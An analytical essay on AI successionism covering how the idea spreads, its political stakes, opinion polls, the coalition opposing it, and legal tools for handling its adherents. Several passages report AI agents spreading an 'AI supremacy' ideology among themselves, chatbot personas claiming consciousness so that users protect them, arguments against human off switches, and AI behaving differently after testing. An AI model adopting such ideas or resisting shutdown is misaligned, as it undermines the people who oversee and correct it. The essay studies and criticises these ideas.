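Until recently, ideas needed people to repeat them, but chatbots can now do so too. Kulveit argues that chatbots spread softer forms of successionism, such as talk of partnership between humans and AI, cosmic evolution or the moral claims of machines. He says that without moderation, the chatbot personalities that last are often those that claim to be conscious or form emotional bonds with users, because users then protect and promote them. But he says companies want their chatbots to seem harmless, and often tell them to deny being conscious. He placed Anthropic's 2025 models in between, since they would call succession theoretically possible but stress protecting humans. He thinks the overall effect is unclear.

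An experiment from August 2026 shows that ideas can also pass from one AI to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents work together on a programming task. They first used another AI to breed versions of an ideological message that spread well, then gave one agent the ideology and told it to spread it to the others. They counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the ideology in its own memory file at the end.

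One of the ideologies was "AI supremacy", which calls for AIs to be free of humans and dominant over them. It spread among agents running on three of the models tested, but not on three others, including two of Anthropic's. The researchers belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Concern for the welfare of AIs, a much milder idea, spread on nearly all the models. Messages about quite different subjects also tended to develop the same themes of consciousness and survival. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them.

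These results fit Kulveit's claim that softer ideas spread more easily. But the researchers planted the ideologies and selected the messages for their ability to spread, so the experiment shows only that this kind of spread is possible. It did not test whether the agents could convince a human. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

Kulveit's larger worry is that AIs could sustain ideas that are disastrous for people. In a 2026 follow-up, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, he recalls an 1856 prophecy that the ancestors of the Xhosa people of southern Africa would return and drive out the British if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief disappeared, as beliefs tend to when they ruin the people who hold them. An idea that spread mainly between AIs could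 ruin people and still survive, just as a virus that lives mainly in bats can be deadly to humans without dying out. One of the dangers he lists is that people will come to see AIs as their rightful successors and give them resources.

A sceptical reader answered that most of the world's ideas already spread without help from the Xhosa, yet those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI culture to become hostile to humans automatically. But the Xhosa can still choose which ideas to act on, and Kulveit worries that machines might become very good at influencing such choices.

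### Is it fair to explain away a belief?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agrees with Kulveit that the forces that spread ideas are powerful and underrated. But he thinks the essay was probably a small step backwards, because it tied a general theory to an attack on one ideology. He compares it to a course on biased thinking that keeps using Republicans as its examples. He also thinks it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. He wanted three essays, or one in three parts: the first would describe neutrally how belief systems spread, the second would argue against successionism, and the third would explain why successionism spreads.

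Ngo adds that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. He even suggests reading Kulveit's essay as a new weapon that the safety movement has developed against its rivals, though both sides have long psychoanalysed each other. (He admits to having done something similar himself, in an essay that used "wokeness" to introduce a general idea about power.)

Psychological appeal could also explain why people believe AI will cause a catastrophe. One reader of Kulveit's post cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy this belief because it makes them feel they know a hugely important secret. Another wondered whether being nearly certain of doom might be comfortable, since more bad news hardly hurts and nobody can blame you for failing to prevent it. People who try to save the world from AI can also see themselves as heroes.

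Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom, and has notes on it, but that others had already written about it well. He added that readers get confused when he explains the theory without an example, and that any example would have been controversial, because explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. He accepted that he could have used several examples. His reply answers the charge of bias better than the complaint about order. Kulveit does give arguments against successionism, such as that people today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later, but he puts them in an appendix.

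Ngo's complaint matters because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a very unreliable way to learn chemistry, but he was right, and other chemists could check. Similarly, Shiller's argument would be just as strong if every successionist had adopted the view to feel better about their job.

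The origin of a belief matters when we rely on someone's judgement instead of checking their reasons. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that succession would be good. Suppose also that 10 percent of AI engineers would believe it was good if that were true, and 8 percent would believe it even if it were false, because the belief is comforting. Learning that one engineer believes it should then raise our estimate only to about 56 percent. If impartial experts would believe it 10 percent of the time when it was true and 1 percent of the time when it was false, learning that one expert believes it should raise our estimate to about 91 percent. Learning that more engineers believe it would not help much if they all found it comforting for the same reason.

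An engineer's confidence that succession would be good is weak evidence if that belief makes the engineer's work easier to live with, but any argument the engineer gives still needs an answer. The same is true of safety researchers whose careers depend on AI being dangerous, and of nearly everyone else, because most people have a strong motive to believe that replacing them would be wrong.

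## Whether belief in AI succession is a political matter

Belief in AI succession is a political matter only if the people who hold it could impose the result on everyone else. Millions of Christians expect Christ to return and bring history to an end, and hardly anyone thinks voters need to respond. Free societies let people hold beliefs like this, whether or not they have good reasons for them.

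### The argument for public concern

The argument that they could has five steps:

1. Only a few people can build the most advanced AI.
2. What those people want can affect what they build.
3. The result would bind everyone, perhaps permanently.
4. Most of the people it would bind have not agreed to it.
5. So what the builders want is a matter of public concern.

Jasmine Sun made the first claim in her interview with Qureshi and cited the salaries AI labs pay as a sign of how scarce the talent is. She thinks beliefs matter mainly because they influence whether young people choose careers making AI safer or making it more powerful. But "a few" still means thousands of people at several rival companies. If one of them resigned over a philosophical disagreement, the company would probably still release its next model.

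An engineer's beliefs could affect the design of an AI's off switch. In an extract from David A. Price's essay, reposted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. An engineer who agreed with him might put less effort into making sure that people can shut an AI down. This example is hypothetical, since Sutton doesn't design any of the leading models.

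How much one believer could do depends on how a lab makes decisions. Suppose 2 percent of a lab's staff are successionists, and five randomly chosen employees decide whether to adopt each safety measure. The chance that at least one of the five is a successionist is about 10 percent, but the chance that at least three are is only about 1 in 13,000. Successionists would therefore have very little power over decisions that need a majority, and much more over work that one person can quietly neglect.

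The claim that AI succession would bind everyone is stronger. Samuel writes in Vox that several technology investors whom she counts as successionists want to escape democratic governments by founding new cities or space colonies. Unlike a start-up city, which binds only the people who move there, a superintelligence that ran the Earth would bind everyone, and nobody could move away from it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what people would lose under AI succession. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A town that lets software time its traffic lights keeps control as long as the council can tell the software to favour buses over cars. The most complete loss comes when a group can no longer set goals at all, for instance because it has ceased to exist. Humans who survived under a successor could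 still make everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner, but could no longer set goals for the world as a whole.

Chin and colleagues also argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause humanity to lose some control, even if no AI gains the control that people lose. If they are right, we could lose control of the future even if every successionist changed their mind.

Most people have not agreed to any of this, and using a chatbot does not show that they have. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey from the summer of 2026, 72 percent of American adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than 10 percent would let AI make the final decision about a loan or a prisoner's parole. Sam Altman said, in a remark Torres quotes, that if he weren't involved he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

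Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "public concern" means. A hospital should not ask an anaesthetist whether she believes in God, but it would want to know if she thought her patients would be better off never waking up. That belief matters because of her job, and would be harmless in a novelist. The argument therefore supports asking questions of people who can affect how advanced AI turns out, but not treating everyone who shares their opinion as a threat.

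The argument also applies to other aims. An executive who wants to dominate the market, or a general who wants to win a war, might build something that binds everyone without their consent. But a company chasing profit would fail by its own standards if it caused a catastrophe, so fines and lawsuits can make it more careful. A successionist who considers humanity's replacement a good outcome would have less reason to avoid it.

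### Looking for a decision that the belief changed

Nobody appears to have documented an AI company or government making a different decision because someone involved wanted AI to succeed humanity. The best-known effect of this belief is still its effect on Elon Musk, who reportedly got involved in AI to oppose Larry Page's views.

The other possible examples are weak. According to Vox, Garry Tan invested in Guillaume Verdon's company, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers. But Tan says he wants abundance for humans, and someone can invest in the company without sharing Verdon's philosophy. Jaron Lanier, whom Torres quotes, says some people in AI refuse to have a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. That would be a major decision, but it affects their own families, and Lanier does not name the people involved.

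The lack of an example is weak evidence that successionism has not affected what AI labs build. Torres and Samuel would have had every reason to publish an example, but labs keep most of their training decisions secret, and an engineer who neglected a safeguard would be unlikely to write down why. It is plausible that builders' aims affect what they build, but this remains unproven for successionism.

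### The case for leaving it alone

Sceptics can grant that AI might bind everyone and still think successionism is the wrong thing to worry about, because profit and rivalry explain AI companies' behaviour much better than philosophy does. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 even leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. Investors' demand for returns and governments' fear of their rivals would remain even if every successionist left the industry.

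Companies also have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since few customers would pay for an assistant that pursued its own goals. Their written policies treat loss of control as a danger. Chin and colleagues note that xAI lists it as one of two major categories of risk, and that Google DeepMind's policy covers models that might undermine human control. Both companies had employees at Faggella's New York symposium. Whatever their own views, these employees work under policies meant to prevent an outcome that some other guests hoped for.

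Attention can also make a tiny group look large and draw new recruits to it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. AI is already affecting people in more ordinary ways, too. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm needs help now, and may wonder why legislators are discussing a gathering of successionists in a mansion.

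Politics is a poor way to deal with odd opinions. John Stuart Mill wrote that people should be free to publish the view that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. In 1947, Hollywood studios began to blacklist writers and directors they suspected of being communists. The blacklist did nothing to catch the Soviet spies who did exist, and it ruined the careers of people who had no secrets to give away.

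This case is strong and probably right about what mainly drives the companies. But while rivalry explains why a company hurries, it does not determine how carefully a particular engineer builds a shutdown mechanism. A company can rewrite its own policies, and they work only if the people who carry them out want them to. The point about present harms is also weaker than it looks, because a legislator can require human oversight of both loan decisions and superintelligence. Quinnipiac's respondents did not treat present and future risks as alternatives either, as 73 percent in the same poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

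The blacklist is a good reason not to hunt for people who believe in AI succession, but it does not justify letting the head of an AI lab keep quiet about a plan to replace humanity. Derek Shiller owes the public only good arguments when he defends replacement in a philosophy journal, while someone with the power to act on those arguments also owes the public an explanation.

### Could people consent to it?

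If the whole world voted on whether to build a successor that would replace humanity, and 99 percent voted yes, the other 1 percent would be about 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany.

Majorities already impose taxes and wars on people who voted against them, but those people can usually campaign to reverse the decision or move to another country. The 83 million could do neither. Most democracies also protect some rights from majorities, most clearly the right not to be killed, so a vote could not make a violent replacement acceptable.

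Children raise a further problem, because there are more than two billion of them and their parents would have to decide for them. An adult Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion and die, but courts usually overrule parents who refuse one for a child. If parents may not risk one child's life for their own convictions, it is hard to see how they could agree to end every child's future for the sake of a theory about consciousness.

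If everyone alive chose to have no children, the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist, so none of them could complain. If humans survived under a permanent successor, however, later generations would be bound by an arrangement they hadn't consented to. Peaceful extinction is therefore easier to defend than permanent subordination if only the consent of future people matters, even though most people think extinction is worse. This suggests that lack of consent is only part of what is wrong with replacing humanity. Many people also think that something valuable would be lost, even if nobody was left to object.

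Even unanimous consent might not be enough to justify AI succession. Nobody can inspect a mind that does not exist yet, so people could agree only to a description of the successor, which might be wrong. They might also change their minds once it was too late. And something can be a bad idea even if everyone involved agrees to it, as with a duel.

Under Shiller's gradual version, each person would choose whether to have children, which seems to avoid the need for a vote. But complete replacement would need almost everyone to agree in every generation, or else somebody would have to put pressure on the people who refused. If 1 percent of people declined to take part, and they and their descendants had three children per couple, their numbers would grow by half in each generation. After twelve generations, or about 360 years, there would be more humans than there are today. Shiller rules out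 force, so his proposal would probably end with humans still around.

Supporters of superintelligence can also appeal to consent, because a permanent ban would bind people who never agreed to it, including patients whom a superintelligence might have cured. In an open letter that Torres quotes, Scott Alexander writes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave us in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that doing nothing needs no justification. A ban would need good reasons, because its effects would be irreversible for patients who died while it lasted. But people could repeal it later, so it would leave the choice open for everyone else.

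*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles endorsed by a broad coalition, would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it is safe. It also rules out any AI development that would irreversibly limit people's power over their own future. Under these principles, the public could approve a superintelligence but not a permanent successor to humanity.

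### What the polls asked

Pollsters do not appear to have recently asked a representative sample whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity. Max Tegmark's 2017 survey offered such a future as an option, but its respondents had chosen to take part. Pollsters have asked about human control and superintelligence, which are close enough to be informative.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe. It published the results of two surveys in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *AI Principles* (2026). The other relevant polls come from Rutgers, Quinnipiac, and the Associated Press with the research organisation NORC. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports their results.

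| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute, 19 to 20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Whether "Humanity must remain in control of AI" and choose what to delegate | 83% agreed and about 4% disagreed |
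| Rutgers, 5 July to 1 August 2026 | 5,154 US adults, not a random sample | Whether AI may decide alone on matters such as hiring, loans and parole | Fewer than 10% said yes |
| Labow for AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% said extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% said very or somewhat concerned |

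In one question in the February 2026 poll, 80 percent of respondents preferred a statement that began "AI should serve people, not replace them" to one about moving fast with few rules. The preferred statement also included promises to protect children, privacy and family relationships, and to hold companies responsible for harm. The alternative did not mention replacing anyone. A voter could have chosen the first statement out of concern for children without having any view on humanity's successor, so the question does not directly test support for successionism.

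The question in the table is cleaner, but people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially if the statements sound reasonable. The 4 percent who disagreed are not necessarily successionists, because in most surveys a few percent of people choose almost any answer, by mistake or as a joke. The best reason to trust the general result is that AP-NORC, which was not campaigning for anything, also found that about eight in ten people wanted human control.

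Americans are much less united about stopping AI altogether. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of respondents in the 2025 survey said superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34 percent would allow it once it could be made safe and controllable. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Shortly before the midterm elections, however, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results are compatible, since someone can want better medical software but oppose superintelligence.

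Many people also expect superhuman AI without wanting it, and their resignation is easy to mistake for consent. Future of Life Institute (2025), the full analysis of the autumn survey, found that a majority believed someone would develop it. Discussing AI's risks with the Associated Press, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

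All of these polls are American, so they can't show what humanity as a whole thinks. They do show that successionists would face overwhelming opposition in the country that is home to most of the best-known ones. Sun spent weeks interviewing people in China and concluded that they embrace AI out of pragmatism rather than optimism, because they think it is coming anyway. Those interviews did not measure how many of them would accept an AI successor.

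Majority opinion doesn't show who is right about AI succession. Majorities have been badly wrong about moral questions before, and a successionist may hope that they are wrong about this one too. But reformers who believed the majority was wrong about slavery still had to change the law and other people's minds.

### An unusual coalition

Opposition to replacing humanity has brought together people who agree on little else. In October 2025, five months before the declaration, a statement called for the same conditional ban on superintelligence. Its signatories included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the Duchess of Sussex, five Nobel laureates and an adviser to the Pope on AI.

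The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced it for the Future of Life Institute as the work of faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations. The declaration mentions successionism in one sentence: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." Most of its principles are about children, monopolies, privacy and who is liable when AI causes harm.

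The endorsers come from several camps:

- On the religious side are the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and the Congress of Christian Leaders.
- Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck represent the populist right.
- The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute speak for organised labour.
- AI safety campaigners include ControlAI and Pause AI, along with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

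The length of the list is not a good measure of the coalition's strength. The list includes a sports photography website, and one well-funded institute organised the October statement and promoted the declaration. But a union with more than a million members does not sign a statement merely because an institute asks, and it is rare for Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to sign the same document.

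The members joined for different reasons and would disagree if the question changed. Unions mainly want to protect jobs and wages, so they might accept powerful AI if workers shared in the gains. Religious leaders could still object, because many of them believe that human dignity comes from God and does not depend on work or income. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human." AI safety campaigners may one day accept superintelligence if someone proves that it is safe, but that proof would not satisfy the unions or the religious leaders.

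Samuel also opposes successionism but rejects part of the Pope's view, which she takes to be that people should use technology to treat disease but not to enhance the species. Writing in Vox, she calls this inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, reshaped our jaws by changing our diet. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". Samuel wants a humanism that can say which changes to accept. Against the successionists, she argues that things are always valuable to someone, never from the point of view of the cosmos, and that "we're valuable to us."

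Her argument explains why humans may care about their own survival, but it would not satisfy Shiller, because the artificial beings he imagines would be valuable to themselves too. The declaration offers a more practical answer in its principle that nobody should design AI systems that deserve to be legal persons. If developers followed it, humans would not have to weigh the interests of conscious machines against their own. A successionist would call the absence of such machines a great loss, but the machines would not exist to suffer it.

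The coalition's members also do not divide neatly into Torres's two sides. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* asks readers which team they are on, and quotes Sutton's advice that "we should not resist" succession. Effective Altruism Estonia has endorsed the declaration, even though effective altruism is one of the TESCREAL ideologies. Faggella, who would surely belong to Team Posthuman, has called for slowing down.

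People in the AI industry already use belief in succession against one another. After Musk's "bootloader" post in October 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI publicly asked Marc Andreessen whether he agreed with Musk that humanity was building its successor species. A month later, AI companies were arguing over which of them wanted to hand power to machines. Accusations like these can force powerful people to state their views, but they also give companies a reason to exaggerate their rivals' views.

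### Forecasts of a war

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects the disagreement to lead to war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divides people into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines he calls artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that the artilects would exterminate humanity. He thinks the Terrans will eventually conclude that they have to attack before the machines become too powerful to stop, and that the Cosmists will anticipate this and arm themselves. He predicts that a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions. De Garis leans towards the Cosmists, but he has serious doubts about what he might be helping to bring about.

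De Garis reasons like a country on the brink of war that would rather strike first than risk being struck, and he expects both sides to think this way. His reasoning is coherent, but it depends on both sides being large and certain of their beliefs, and successionists appear to be few. He also supports his predicted death toll by extrapolating from the rising numbers killed in major wars, but no war since 1945 has killed as many as the Second World War.

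In the October 2026 essay *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres thinks *AI 2040* fails to consider how the change from human to AI rule would happen. Torres argues that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want AI to take over. Some supporters expect everyone else to agree once they understand what AI rule would offer. Torres finds this highly doubtful, because most people do not want to live as software or colonise other galaxies.

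The figure of 8.3 billion is rhetorical, since nobody has polled the world's population. Even in the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 11 percent of likely American voters preferred to let AI "run with more independence". But Torres's argument does not depend on near-unanimity. If only a tenth of the world's population strongly objected to a permanent transfer of power, over 800 million people would have no peaceful way to reverse it.

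Torres and de Garis differ most on what opponents should do. De Garis expects arguments to fail because each side would think it had everything to lose. Torres presents the essay as a hypothesis about what might happen, not as advice, and advocates no response "beyond debate and persuasion".

Qureshi's summary of the interview with Sun mentions a Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Sun connects the violence to anger at companies for gambling with people's futures, not to successionism. She compares the present with the automation of American factories in the twentieth century, when unions could bargain over new machines and win higher wages in return. Most office workers today have no union, and most people know nobody at an AI lab. She says that some people, with no one to negotiate with, turn to whatever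 means they can find.

If Sun is right, giving people ways to object and be heard would do more to prevent violence than winning a debate about the cosmos. Attacks on researchers would not stop AI, because companies would hire replacements and spend more on guards. Anyone who firebombs a house to save humanity is also deciding for everyone without asking them, as they accuse AI companies of doing.

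## How lawmakers, employers and the public can deal with groups that hold the view

Someone who firebombs an AI executive's house and someone who writes an angry essay about him may agree about everything except what to do, yet only one of them belongs in prison. People who want AI to succeed humanity deserve the same distinction:

| What the person does | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
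| Believes | A researcher privately thinks a conscious AI would deserve to replace us | None |
| Advocates | She publishes an essay saying so | Argument |
| Influences decisions | She chooses which safety tests her company runs | Questions about her aims, and checks that apply to anyone in her job |
| Acts dangerously | She secretly disables a safeguard | Dismissal, a court order or prosecution |

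The response should match the most serious thing there is evidence for. An engineer's belief in succession does not show that she has weakened a safeguard, and an engineer who skips a safety check to meet a deadline can put people at the same risk as one who skips it because she believes in succession.

Influence is the hardest level to deal with, because a person who has it may never do anything wrong, but if she does, it could be too late to respond.

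### Aum Shinrikyo and the loyalty tests

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows what can happen when authorities are slow to respond to a group's conduct. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and that killing people could benefit their souls. The group recruited chemists, physicists and doctors, and built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

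The most useful warnings about Aum Shinrikyo were its earlier crimes. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who was working against the group, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 they killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto, where police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. By the end of that year police had found traces of sarin in soil near one of the group's compounds, but they did not raid the compound until two days after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack.

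Beliefs alone would have been a poor guide to which Aum members were involved in crimes. Aum had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, and prosecutors charged about 190 of them, fewer than 2 percent. After the attack, a government commission declined to ban the group under an old law against subversion. In 1999 Japan instead passed a law that allows surveillance of organisations that have committed indiscriminate mass murder, so surveillance depends on what a group has done.

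Successionists have no comparable record of violence. Training the most advanced AI takes a huge data centre, which is harder to hide than a chemical plant, but a stolen copy of a trained model could be carried in a suitcase.

The United States made the opposite mistake in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees. Over the next decade officials screened about five million people and dismissed around 2,700, while some 12,000 resigned. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the federal employment service, was among those dismissed. The board that heard her case did not know who had accused her, and one member asked whether she had written to the Red Cross to object to separating donated blood by race. She lost her appeal in 1951 because the Supreme Court split evenly.

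Loyalty oaths also punished the wrong people. In 1950 the University of California dismissed 31 academics who refused to sign an anti-communist oath, though nobody had shown that they were communists. A Soviet agent would have signed. An AI company that made its staff swear they did not want machines to take over would probably keep the employees who were willing to lie and lose some of its most scrupulous ones.

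In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), Justice William O. Douglas criticized earlier rulings that had let the government prosecute "active" communists but not nominal ones. He thought this only distinguished deep belief from casual belief, and complained that to apply it, "the investigator roams at will through all of the beliefs of the witness". Anyone who tried to separate committed successionists from lukewarm ones would face the same problem.

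### When advocacy becomes a crime

*Brandenburg* also set the American test for when the government may punish advocacy. A Ku Klux Klan leader had told a filmed rally that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison, under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if:

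1. the speech is directed at producing lawless action
2. that action is imminent
3. the speech is likely to produce it.

An essay arguing that machines should inherit the Earth would meet none of the three conditions. It would not normally advocate a crime, because building superintelligence is legal in the United States. If Congress banned it, an essay urging engineers to build it anyway would advocate a crime, but the Constitution would still protect the essay if the crime was years away. A speaker who told an excited crowd outside a data centre to break in at once and free the AI might meet all three.

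No court appears to have applied the test to successionism, but the test is secure. A commentary also titled *Brandenburg v. Ohio* calls the ruling the controlling precedent on illegal advocacy, and the Supreme Court relied on it again in 2023 in a case about online threats.

The test restrains only governments, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing someone over an essay. It also does not protect preparation for violence. The Court distinguished teaching that violence is morally right from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action." Police who find a group assembling the means to commit a crime do not have to wait until the crime is imminent.

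### Protection at work

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate because of religion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, explains in its guidance *Section 12* (2021) that a religion need not involve a god. A religious belief typically concerns "ultimate ideas" about "life, purpose, and death" and is part of a comprehensive system of belief. Courts also look for outward signs, such as ceremonies. The guidance's examples protect a man who practises an ancient Egyptian faith in a group of fewer than ten people, but not a woman who says her favourite band is essentially her religion.

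Someone who believes that humans exist to create a greater mind, and who organises her life around that belief, might qualify for protection from religious discrimination at work. A member of Anthony Levandowski's AI church would have had a stronger case. An effective accelerationist who mainly wants fewer regulations probably would not qualify, because the EEOC says that political and economic philosophies are not religions. No court appears to have ruled on any of these situations.

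The guidance does not bind courts, and one part of it has been out of date since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer who refuses to accommodate a religious practice must show that accommodating it would substantially burden the business. Suppose an engineer said that her faith forbade her to build off switches for AI. Her employer might have to give her other work if it could do so easily, but it could still have someone else build the switch. California, home to most of the leading American labs, also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which could protect successionists whose views are not religious.

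British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Tim Nicholson, who had been head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, said it had dismissed him because of his beliefs about climate change. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) sets out the criteria that the Employment Appeal Tribunal used in his case, *Grainger v. Nicholson*. To qualify for protection:

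1. The person must genuinely hold the belief.
2. It must be more than an opinion based on the information available at present.
3. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life.
4. It must be reasonably cogent, serious, coherent and important.
5. It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity, and must not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

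A forecast that AI will replace humanity would probably fail the second criterion because new evidence could change it, but the moral claim that replacement would be good could pass. A casual remark might fail the fourth criterion, while a position worked out as carefully as Derek Shiller's would easily meet it.

The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet, because many people would say that wanting humanity to end is incompatible with human dignity. According to the New Law Journal, the judge in *Grainger* said that a racist or homophobic political philosophy would fail, but that genuine belief in socialism, communism or free-market capitalism might qualify.

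The Employment Appeal Tribunal made the fifth criterion much easier to meet in *Forstater v CGD Europe and others* (2021). Maya Forstater lost her position at a think tank after colleagues complained about her posts saying that people cannot change sex. A lower tribunal held that her belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society. The appeal tribunal overturned that decision, ruling that the criterion excludes only beliefs whose expression would be akin to Nazism or totalitarianism. It noted that Forstater did not seek to destroy anyone's rights.

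On that reading, Shiller's proposal would probably qualify, because he rules out force and would let people keep having children. A belief that AI may kill anyone who resists it almost certainly would not. The outcome is uncertain for a belief that AI should take permanent control of governments without harming anyone. A tribunal might see that as totalitarian, but nobody appears to have brought such a case.

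Legal protection for a belief does not cover everything an employee does because of it. *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions & Anor*, published by The National Archives, concerns a Christian doctor who would not agree to use transgender people's preferred pronouns when assessing them. He lost his appeal in 2022, largely because the tribunal distinguished his beliefs from the way he wanted to act on them at work. An engineer who refused to test an AI system's off switch because of successionist beliefs might lose a discrimination claim for a similar reason.

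The *Grainger* criteria still apply, but employers must also show that their response to an objectionable expression of a protected belief is proportionate. The Court of Appeal held this in *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), where it found that a school had unlawfully dismissed an employee over Facebook posts about sex education and gender. A British AI company would therefore need more than embarrassing press coverage to justify dismissing a successionist.

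### The British definition of extremism

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* covers people who promote an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance and who aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace parliamentary democracy, or to deliberately make it easier for others to do either.

Permanent rule by AI would replace parliamentary democracy, but the UK government's definition of extremism also requires an ideology to be based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The government says that "intolerance" here means an actively repressive approach. Lawful campaigns to change the constitution are not extremism, so the definition would not cover someone who wanted voters to choose an AI ruler, though it would probably cover someone who wanted to impose one by force.

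The guidance tells officials to look first at a person's intention. If that is unclear, they should look for a pattern of behaviour, typically at least three incidents in six months. It also says, "Simply holding a belief, regardless of its substance, is rightly protected under law."

The definition of extremism guides government departments in decisions such as whom to fund or meet, but it does not create a crime. A questioner on Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called it "not a legal definition as such", and a minister said there is no explicit offence of extremism, according to Westminster Brief.

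The definition was still in force in the spring of 2026. In March the UK government's *Protecting what matters* criticised the previous government for not embedding it properly and promised to train officials to use it. Later that month the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that this work was under way and that the government was reviewing its rules on whom to engage with (Parallel Parliament, *Radicalism*, 2026). The government's plans mention Islamists, the extreme right and the extreme left, but not people who want AI to replace humanity.

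### Rules that ignore motive

Most existing proposals for regulating AI would treat a successionist and a cancer researcher alike if they built the same system. The case for this approach is that a disaster could have many causes. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. A wish to give AI a "fresh start" without humans is one of four motives they imagine for the individuals. A law aimed at that motive would leave nearly every other route open.

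Safety tests could catch a dangerous system whatever its builders want. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would require companies to put advanced AI through a government testing programme before deploying it. The programme would include assessments by outsiders and attempts to break the system's safeguards. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

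But a test finds only what its designers know how to look for, and an AI may behave differently once the test is over. A rule that applies at deployment could also come too late if a system escaped during development. The minimum fine would be $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could afford. It would deter an executive even less if he were a successionist who believed that the future of the cosmos was at stake.

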